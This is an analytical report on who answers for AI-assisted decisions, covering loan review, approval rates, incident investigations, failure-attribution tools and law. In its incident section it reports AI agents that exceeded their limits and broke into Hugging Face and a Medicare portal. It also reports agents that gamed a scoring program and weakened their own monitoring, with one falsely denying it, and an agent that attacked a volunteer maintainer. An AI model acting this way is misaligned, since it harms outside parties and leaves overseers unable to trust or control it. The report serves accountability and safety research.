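Many consultants kept the screen turned away from the customer and invented reasons for the decision, such as a new income threshold due to inflation. "How should the customer know?" one asked. Such invented reasons are the danger described in the argument from opacity, but opacity was only part of the consultants' motive. They also feared for their jobs if customers realised that consultants only relayed a machine's decisions, so they might have hidden a clear explanation too.

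Mayer and colleagues call this practice "masking". It can also hide errors in the data. Suppose the page lists a customer's income as too low, but the consultant can see that it is well above average. The tool may be using an outdated record, as in the case of the refused applicant. If the consultant blames inflation instead, the customer gets a false reason and the record stays unchanged. The study does not report whether any of the puzzling refusals came from bad data, and masking would have made that hard to discover.

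Staff at the plant-breeding company began in the same way. Seed sorters had judged seeds by hand and eye until machines took over. At first, the sorters told the company's supply chain managers that a rejected batch had poor colour, even if colour was not why the model rejected it. The managers complained that this did not help them decide which country to send each batch to. The sorters then studied the machines' images, noticed recurring features and ran small projects to see how those features related to growth in the field. Eventually they learned what the machine's output predicted and could point to part of an image and say that some seeds might come up late, but they still did not know how the model computed that output.

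The recruiters instead showed senior managers their tool's personality scores for candidates as objective facts, although one recruiter had "no clue" why the tool had picked out particular traits. When managers asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad, the recruiters worked with the developers for four months on a clearer report that compared each candidate with the firm's high and low performers. Managers liked it and began to base interview questions on the low scores.

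Mayer and colleagues judge these practices by whether clients accepted the decisions, but acceptance is a poor measure of whether the explanations were true. The recruiters' report became more persuasive, but nobody learned more about why the model favoured a candidate. The sorters had at least compared the images with what grew, though managers also used the sorters' explanations to refuse buyers refunds.

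The main difference between the bank and the other two was how often the same people met. Supply chain managers and senior managers came back with objections, and staff had to improve. A loan customer applied once or a few times over several years, assumed the consultant knew best and tried another bank. An applicant is therefore a weak forum in Bovens's sense, and a bank would do better if someone who sees hundreds of refusals, such as a complaints panel, also questioned its explanations. SmarterArticles' blog article *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that the three researchers returned to this point in Harvard Business Review in July 2026, saying that the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer where staff could not keep learning from the people they answered to.

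### What AI professionals say gets in the way

People who build, study or advise on AI describe different obstacles than people who work with customers do. *No One to Blame* draws on 15 published papers and 27 interviews, 13 of them with technical specialists, seven with lawyers and seven with people who study AI's social effects. It sorts the conditions that prevent accountability into nine categories.

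| Category | What happens | How it could arise at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | So many teams and companies contribute that nobody stands out as answerable | The designer blames the supplier, which blames the model developer |
| Sanction incapacity | The law cannot reach or punish the party at the centre | The complaint is about an agent |
| Regulatory gap | Rules are unclear, or practitioners have never heard of them | The designer does not know the relevant standards |
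| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain the decision or trace its source | Nobody knows why the agent chose the old record |
| Moral incapacity | The party at the centre cannot understand consequences | A reprimand means nothing to an agent |
| Temporal rationalization | The system outpaces its overseers, or changes until old records no longer describe it | The supplier updates the model every month |
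| Accountability displacement | People pass responsibility on, or hold it without authority | The officer's name is on a process the officer cannot change |
| Ideological rationalization | People describe AI as inevitable or beyond control | Managers say that nobody could have done anything |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed or profit comes before accountability | The daily target rules out a longer review |

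The paper also identifies eight links through which these conditions reinforce each other. For example, commercial secrecy makes systems more opaque, which makes it harder for overseers to keep up. A long supply chain gives everyone somebody else to blame, which one engineer compared to Boeing blaming a parts supplier. The paper counted a link only if at least three coded passages described it, so the links reflect what people believe about causes, and the paper did not test those beliefs.

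The paper's boldest claim is that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". That seems right where accountability would require punishing software. It is less convincing for practitioners who don't know the relevant standards, because an employer could train them. Under the paper's definition, such training would be a change to the arrangement rather than effort within it, which makes the claim hard to disprove.

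The professionals interviewed for the paper did not treat model opacity as the main obstacle to accountability. Opacity was the most frequent theme in the published papers, with 54 of 315 coded passages, but it accounted for only 16 of 248 in the interviews. The interviewees said more about unclear rules (38 passages) and about responsibility spread across companies (24) or within one (23). These counts depend on what the interviewers asked, in a project with a broader purpose, and one person coded all the transcripts.

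The interviewees also rarely mentioned the bank employees' main complaint. The paper's theme of "nominal responsibility", the closest to Lee and colleagues' asymmetry, appears in only three interview passages. Few interviewees seem to have had jobs that involved dealing with customers in person, so this may reflect whom the researchers interviewed more than how often the problem occurs.

As an illustration, the paper turns its 20 themes into questions and applies them to OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. After its proposed code was rejected, one OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a programming library. The agent had a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The volunteer estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. The exercise detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The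 researchers picked the case because it was compelling, and it is hard to know whether 17 is a high score until someone applies the questions to a well-run process.

### What an approval rate can show

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are in control may start by measuring how often they approve what agents propose. A coding agent, for instance, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command, and the software can log every reply. This approval rate takes little work to collect, but it is easy to misread.

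Two loan officers with the same approval rate can differ widely in how many errors they catch. Suppose each reviews the day's 240 files, 23 of which are flawed, and approves 95% of them, sending back 12. If the first officer sends back 12 flawed files, that officer has caught about half the errors. If the second sends back 12 sound files, that officer has caught none and has delayed 12 people unnecessarily.

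A very high rate reveals more, provided the organisation knows how often its agents are wrong:

share of errors caught ≤ (1 − approval rate) ÷ error rate

At a 99% approval rate and the bank's 9.6% error rate, the officer can have caught at most about 10% of the errors, even if every rejection was correct. An approval rate can therefore prove that review is failing but not that it is working, because it doesn't show whether the rejections were correct.

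A change in the approval rate over time is just as ambiguous. If an officer approved 90% of files in the first month and 98% a year later, the agents may have improved, the officer may have stopped reading the files, or the officer may have learned from results. One seed sorter told Mayer and colleagues about sometimes disagreeing with the machine, then hearing from buyers that the seed was good. Experience can also reduce compliance. A crew member told Lee and colleagues that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspection, then went back to doing what they liked. And if an experienced user lets an agent act without asking, the log no longer has approvals to count.

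Approval times are ambiguous, because a ten-second approval may come from an expert who saw what mattered or from someone who saw nothing. A radiologist in Lee and colleagues' study wanted systems to adapt to their users, because specialists need brief signals and trainees need fuller explanations. Where people have to defend disagreement, as in the recruiting director's team, a high approval rate may mostly reflect how awkward it is to say no. The bank could distinguish some of these explanations by recording an officer's approval rates for sound and flawed files separately, in the first month and again after a year. An officer who has learned from experience should approve more of the sound files without approving more of the flawed ones.

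### What organisations report about themselves

Large surveys cover far more workplaces but ask only a few questions about each. In a global study by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (summarised in BCG, 2025), 10% of organisations said they had given AI decision-making powers. Respondents expected the figure to reach 35% within three years.

Managers may delegate more decisions to AI than company policy provides for. People Managing People's *Your AI Won't Show Up for the Deposition* cites a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, which sells CV-writing tools. More than one in five managers who use AI for personnel decisions admitted that they often let it make the final call without human input. The two surveys asked different people about different things, so the figures don't conflict. A company can sincerely report that it has delegated nothing while some of its managers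 accept whatever the software recommends. The managers' figure may be too low, since the admission reflects badly on them.

Deloitte's 2026 survey of workplace trends found that 64% of respondents considered AI and decision-making very important to their success, but only 5% thought they were leading the way on it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* reports that the consultancy surveyed more than 9,000 business and HR leaders in 89 countries with the research firm Oxford Economics. Neither percentage measures how many organisations have made someone answerable for AI decisions. By definition, few organisations can lead, and Deloitte sells advice to those that feel behind.

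According to People Managing People, many organisations have set up oversight committees, written policies and put an executive's name beside "AI governance", which it calls the easy part. People seem to disagree about who is to blame when something goes wrong. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that studies found a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* adds that non-technical decision-makers often want technical staff to bear the liability. A survey could measure this disagreement directly by asking the head of lending, the process designer and the loan officer separately who would answer for a wrongful loan refusal, and counting how often all three gave the same name.

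### A name for every decision

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles reports that 29 responded. Of these, 55% agreed and 17% strongly agreed, about 21 people in total. Another 17% disagreed to some degree, and 10% were neutral. The organisers chose the panel, so the result shows what a group of informed people think, not how common the view is.

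The experts who agreed had different reasons. Bruno Bioni, director of Data Privacy Brasil, objected that the phrase gives agents a moral and legal status they have not earned. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore feared that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. Among the other experts, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University denied that such governance must fail, and Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo thought the label could be fine when little is at stake.

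A study of more than 1,200 managers offers some support for Chesterman's fear. BCG researchers gave managers identical documents containing errors, attributed either to an AI tool or to an AI "employee". According to BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), managers found 18% fewer errors when the document was attributed to an AI employee. They also assigned nine percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and eight points more to the AI. Fortune (2026) reports that they were more likely to ask a colleague to review the AI employee's work, which one of the researchers called "passing the buck". The effects appeared mainly among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, so calling an AI an employee may have little effect where people don't take the label seriously.

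The article about the panel recommends that organisations "name a human accountable for every decision" and "govern the system, not the agent", so that developers, the deploying company and the people who defined the agent's task share responsibility. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two recommendations, because naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, and courts and newspapers look for a name first. The loan officer is then likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

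Whether the two recommendations conflict depends on whom the organisation names. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* suggests asking whether each agent has a named person accountable for its behaviour, because otherwise nobody monitors it or responds to failures. This is sensible for a single agent, but a separate owner for each of the bank's five steps would bring back part-by-part responsibility. A process owner with authority over the whole chain would let the bank follow both recommendations.

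A named owner need not investigate a failure alone. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* favours open meetings in which staff at every level work out how a failure happened. Air France and KLM convene panels from several disciplines after automation failures, and UCLA Health has committees that look for patterns across incidents. At the bank, such a meeting could bring together the officer who noticed odd income figures and the designer who chose the database. The head of lending could then give the applicant a fuller answer. However, the officer will be less forthcoming if the same meeting decides whom to discipline.

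## Incident investigations and tests of tools that trace failures

Staff who meet after a failure depend on existing records and on people willing to talk. In 2026, AI companies had to explain several failures in which agents did harm nobody had asked for. The best documented is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among these 198.

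METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. (METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities.) Agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found working login details for the company on the public internet, ran commands on its servers and copied private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

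Reasoning traces suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report largely describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task. They had also read the paper about the test, and they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

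The motive matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would have done little to discourage agents that already had them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. The second plan also draws on the traces, in which one agent wrote that the user had asked it to attack the test program and not Hugging Face. It paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A list of its commands would have shown that it paused, but not that it had objected.

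### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI investigated the incident itself and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its main findings. It also invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at its offices. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

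The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, only some of which METR received.

| What METR wants for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that powered the rest |
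| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |

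OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody could rerun the model's decisions the way a bank can rerun a loan application. METR, for example, could not give it a solvable task to see whether it would still look for other agents.

The amount of material was also a problem. Most transcripts contained many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

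METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers checked what they could and found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but doubts it would have noticed a lie. Some of the records may also be unreliable because agents could influence their contents, though METR found only small and obvious alterations.

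METR's independence had limits too. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report indicates any important removals. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. In Bovens's terms, METR was a forum that could question the actor only with the actor's permission and could not impose consequences.

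### The decisions that people made

The two OpenAI documents identify several points at which staff could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What people at OpenAI had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The concern did not lead to an adequate response |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
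| 5–6 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the service, and their activity had made it crash | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about |
| 7 July | The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance | OpenAI resumed the tests |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile with the last unless information was not shared within the company. The leaders who handled the July outage had the authority to keep the tests closed, but they did not know about the message board, which responders had recorded ten days earlier, on 27 June. An investigator can establish this from alerts, messages and interviews without knowing anything about the agents' reasoning.

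OpenAI now says it will clarify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart, which suggests that some of these powers were unclear before. In June, the staff on call let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, they would be expected to pause it unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

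Before the incident, OpenAI already used automated monitors to read reasoning traces in much of its training and coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has expanded its monitoring in response to this incident. An alert also achieves little if nobody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

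OpenAI has answered publicly as a company, saying that the incident "should never have occurred". Its reports identify decision-makers by role, such as "on-call response staff", which may be fair to employees who followed unclear rules. But METR's scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Outsiders therefore examined the agents while OpenAI examined its own staff, so the public has to rely mostly on the company to learn what its staff did, which matters most to human accountability. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. Readers therefore cannot check the wording behind METR's statement that the instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness.

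### A late warning, a weakened monitor and an anonymous agent

In the Medicare case, people mostly had to answer for a delay. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

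OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company waited at least another 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It sent the message to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

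*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) also reports his view that the company took too long. The government had to answer for its own nine days because a senator asked for the documents and the responsible minister released them. The agent's reasoning might explain why a research task turned into a break-in, which would help to prevent another, but it would not explain why OpenAI waited a month to send an email or settle whether it should have telephoned.

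Reasoning matters much more in a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. Two of its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

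OpenAI can still answer for letting agents change the systems that monitor them, and it can take that ability away. But it cannot say whether the agents misunderstood their instructions or were avoiding supervision. Clearer instructions might be enough to fix a misunderstanding, but if the agents were avoiding supervision, OpenAI would have reason to distrust the same model in unrelated work, including work where it has no monitor to disable. The false denial shows that asking the agent is a poor way to find out. Such cases could become harder to explain as newer models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

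The third case is the test case in *No One to Blame*. An OpenClaw agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the programming library Matplotlib, over the rejection of its code. At first the agent's operator was unidentified, so nobody answered for the attack and Shambaugh had no one to ask for a reasoning trace. A trace might have shown whether the operator had told the agent to retaliate, which would affect how much the operator was to blame. But a record connecting the agent's account to its operator would have helped Shambaugh more, and it doesn't require understanding the model.

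### Working back from an outcome to a step

A provenance record shows where each piece of information came from, which component handled it and what that component produced. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* argues that without this record, nobody can calculate responsibility for harm caused by components that each followed their rules. It says the record must have three properties.

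- *Quantifiability* means that the record supports a measurement of how much each component, and the party behind it, contributed to the outcome.
- *Traceability* means that responsibility rests on verified records of what the system did, and on each party's "epistemic position", or what it was able to know.
- *Interventionability* means that the system produces the record continuously, so that people can step in while it is running.

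OpenAI's transcripts were good enough for METR to reconstruct most of the attack, but they did not help OpenAI intervene, because no monitor was reading them at the time. What the people involved knew is harder to record, since a transcript contains what an agent read but not what the on-call staff had heard about the message board on 27 June.

With a suitable record, an investigator can use counterfactual attribution, which means changing part of a past run and checking whether the outcome changes.

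1. Restore the data, instructions and model versions that the system used.
2. Start from the harmful outcome and follow the inputs backwards, listing each step that could have affected it.
3. Replace the output of one of those steps with a correct output.
4. Rerun everything that came after it. If the harm disappears, the step made a difference.
5. Repeat this for the other steps, and for combinations of steps.

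Investigators need to test combinations of corrections because one fault can hide another. Suppose a bank's first agent fetches a payslip and a tax record, both outdated, and the scoring agent refuses the application based on whichever shows the lower income. Correcting both documents would lead to an approval, but correcting either one alone would not. An investigator who tried only one correction at a time would therefore conclude that neither document mattered.

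The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging the difference each correction makes across every possible order of corrections. With two documents, there are two orders, and in both only the second correction reverses the refusal. Each document comes second in one of the two orders, so its share is 0.5. The number of combinations doubles with every additional step, so a run with 20 suspicious steps has more than a million.

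*AUDITA* (2026) compares a system for auditing failures among several agents with these and other methods on two sets of failures. One came from a team of agents solving school mathematics problems, where the errors arose from the models' own behaviour. The other, CulpaBench, uses incidents in a multi-robot facility where the same inputs always lead to the same events, so the researchers could rerun each incident exactly and calculate how much each part had contributed. The competing methods included Shapley values, changing one step at a time, asking a language model to judge the transcript and, for the robots, a statistical detector of unusual events.

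The main measure was responsibility error, which adds up the differences between the shares that a method reports and the true ones:

responsibility error = |reported share₁ − true share₁| + |reported share₂ − true share₂| + …

In the example with two documents, a method that attributed the whole failure to the payslip would have an error of |1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5| = 1, while a perfect answer would have an error of zero. When several faults combine, this measure is better than marking answers right or wrong because it gives credit for identifying part of the cause.

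The "true" shares in CulpaBench measure causal contribution. Calling them responsibility is reasonable for comparing tools, but a robot that blocks a corridor may have contributed half of the cause of a collision without being answerable for any of it. Exact reruns are also much harder outside such a facility, because a lending agent's results vary from run to run.

### How often tools name the right agent and step

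Reruns are expensive, and sometimes impossible because the original model or data is no longer available. A cheaper approach, automated failure attribution, has a language model read the transcript of a failed run and identify the agent and step at fault. The model can assess the whole transcript at once, go through it step by step, or narrow the search by repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error.

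The standard test of tools that trace failures is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as 184 transcripts of failed runs, 126 from automatically designed teams of agents and 58 from a system called Magentic-One. Human experts discussed each transcript until they agreed on the agent and step at fault. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, reported a best accuracy of 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

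The step is harder to find because an agent may act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step at fault as the earliest one whose error causes the failure. In a run with five agents and 50 steps, a random guess would find the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. An accuracy of 14.2% is well above chance in such a run, but the step named is still wrong about six times in seven.

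Later studies have changed the test as well as the tools, so their scores are not always comparable with these.

- *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports an additional score that accepts answers within a fixed distance of the right step. Accepting answers up to two steps away would raise a random guess in a 50-step run from 2% to almost 10%.
- *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) usually withholds the correct answer to the original task, because investigators of real failures often don't have it. It runs its method on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its results may understate what current models can do.
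- *BLADE* (2026) also withholds the answer, and uses a newer version of the benchmark, Who&When Pro, with several types of agent team. Its tests remove information that would reveal where experimenters had inserted an error. Without this precaution, a tool could score well by reading the label.

A more basic difficulty is that some failures have several reasonable explanations. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 examples in which experts can give more than one valid attribution. Larger collections, with up to 9,500 examples, rely on automatic labels and allow only one attribution per example. In the loan case, one expert might point to the agent that fetched the old record and another to the check that couldn't detect it. If a benchmark included only one of these answers, a tool that gave the other would be marked wrong.

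At the 2025 accuracy levels, a tool that examined the bank's 23 flawed decisions a day would name the right agent for about 12 of them and the right step for about three. That may be accurate enough to find a pattern, though not to tell an individual applicant what went wrong. Suppose the first agent caused 150 of the 230 flawed decisions over ten days, and each of the other four caused 20. If the tool is right 53.5% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly, it will name the first agent about 90 times and each of the others about 35 times, so the designer would know to start with the first agent. However, a tool that tended to name whichever agent acted last could point the designer to the wrong agent every time, so the bank would need to check a sample of its answers by hand.

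METR found it much easier to identify agents in the Hugging Face case because they used names on the message board. With the full set of transcripts, it could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. It identified the agent that started the board, the one that found the login details, and one that gave out hundreds of assignments. But all three were running on OpenAI's systems as part of OpenAI's tests. Even a perfect attribution tool could only have named an agent, and an agent could not compensate Hugging Face or explain why the run had continued after 27 June.

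### The loan refusal with a complete record

Suppose the bank stored everything its agents read and wrote on the day it refused the applicant. An investigator restores the file, makes one change at a time and reruns the process 100 times for each version. The results might look like this.

| Change to the original run | Refusals in 100 reruns | Who could have made the change earlier |
|---|---|---|
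| None | 97 | – |
| Give the first agent only the newer income record | 5 | The designer, by adding a date check |
| Give the final check an independent source of income data | 8 | The designer, if the head of lending paid for the source |
| Reword the instructions for drafting the letter | 96 | The designer |
| Use a different model to fetch the records | 60 | The bank or its supplier |

The second row identifies the old record as a cause of the refusal. The third shows that a better check would have stopped nearly all the damage, even with the old record in the file. The last row suggests that the model tends somewhat to prefer the older document, since another model with the same instructions produced fewer refusals.

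An attribution tool that looks for the earliest error would correctly identify the first agent. It would not identify the final check, which followed its instructions exactly, or the missing date check, which is not in the transcript because nobody had added it. A tool that searches only the agents' steps will always place the fault in one of those steps. Using its result to decide who is responsible would therefore bring back part-by-part responsibility, with software in the loan officer's position.

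The table's last column and the bank's own arrangements determine who should answer. The head of lending, as process owner, owes the applicant an explanation and a new decision, even though none of the reruns tested anything she did that day. The designer should explain to her why the first step accepted records of any age. The supplier may owe the bank an explanation of the model's bias toward older documents, particularly if the supplier knew about it. The loan officer answers for how they used the two minutes.

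How much blame each of them deserves depends on facts that reruns cannot reveal. If the designer had asked for a date check in March and the head of lending had postponed it to meet the daily target, the head of lending would deserve more of the blame. The evidence would be an email between the two of them, and a bank that stored only its agents' work might no longer have it.

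## What laws, courts and contracts say about who is responsible

If the refused applicant sued, a court could order the bank to produce that email. What the applicant would have to prove, and against whom, depends on where the bank operates. Laws, rulings and contracts show whom people hold responsible for an AI-heavy process in practice, and what that party has to understand or record, but they can't settle who ought to be responsible.

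### A chatbot's promise and lawyers' invented cases

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada in effect suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

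The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. It asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and did not need to know why the chatbot got the rule wrong. This is close to whole-process responsibility. However, the decision doesn't bind other courts, and because the airline was the only company in the case, the tribunal did not have to decide what a supplier might owe the airline.

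Courts have put more of the burden on individuals when those individuals are lawyers. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because AI tools had fabricated 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief. The court expected lawyers to read and verify every citation they file, wherever it came from. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers for invented citations and removed them from the case, though only one of them had used ChatGPT. The judge did not sanction their firm.

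These rulings hold people responsible for the contents of documents they sign, but they apply less well to the loan officer than they seem to. A lawyer can postpone a filing or refuse to sign it, and citations are easy to check. At five minutes each, 23 quotations take less than two hours. The officer has two minutes per file and can't control how many files arrive. The lawyers also had to understand only the output, since anyone can look up a case to see whether it exists.

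Neither kind of case involved a chain of agents, so both are only analogies for a dispute over the bank's process.

### California removes a defence

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This answers Matthias's worry about machines that learn, at least in court, because a developer can no longer escape a claim just by pointing out that the system acted by itself.

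The law creates no new right to sue and does not impose strict liability. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, present evidence that nobody could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was at fault. A developer could therefore reuse much of the argument that the AI acted autonomously as evidence about foreseeability. This would help the bank little, since it can calculate that about 23 of its decisions each day contain a flaw.

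AB 316 covers the model's developer, any company that modifies the model and the company that uses it. It doesn't determine how a court should divide damages among them, and it doesn't require anyone to keep records or understand the model.

### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes between providers and deployers. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A company that builds a system for its own use also counts as a provider. A deployer uses a system in its work.

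| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is | Applies to credit assessment from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks and monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people, check the input data it controls, and keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
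| 86 | Deployer | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set the new dates by postponing the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14 and 26. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

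The amending regulation does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But Article 86 covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the regulation does postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore predicts that Article 86 will in practice follow the later timetable.

Some banks may have even longer. The duties will apply to a system in use before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank could start using lending agents in November 2027 and remain outside these rules until it made a significant change to their design. Avoiding such a change would be hard for a bank whose supplier regularly replaces the model, although it is arguable which changes the regulation treats as significant.

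Once these duties apply, they will depend on a company's role, and one company can hold several roles. The hypothetical bank designed its own five-step process, so it would probably be both the provider and the deployer. It would then have to design the process so that people can oversee it, and also assign people to do so, which comes close to being responsible for the whole process. A bank that bought a finished system would have only the deployer's duties.

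The Act requires records and some understanding of the system, but not an understanding of each decision. Article 14 covers reviewers' understanding of a system's capacities and limits and their awareness of automation bias. Article 12 does not mention reasoning traces, so a log could show that the first agent fetched an income record at 10.14 without showing why it chose that one. Article 26 requires the people who oversee a system to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time per case, so the bank could argue that two minutes is enough, but a regulator could reply that an officer who cannot open the file has no real authority over it.

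### What model developers must report

Developers of general-purpose models, which other companies adapt for uses such as lending, have had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Developers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must also assess those risks and report serious incidents.

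A voluntary code of practice adds detail to these duties. Constantin reports that developers who follow the code send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the monitorability reports that Korbak and colleagues requested. Following the code doesn't give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that an official standard would provide. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested such a standard by October 2026.

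These filings give a public authority some evidence about whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning, which few other legal duties provide. But they describe a model in general and go to a regulator, so the head of lending could not use one to tell the applicant why an agent chose the older record.

### What a person who is refused credit can ask

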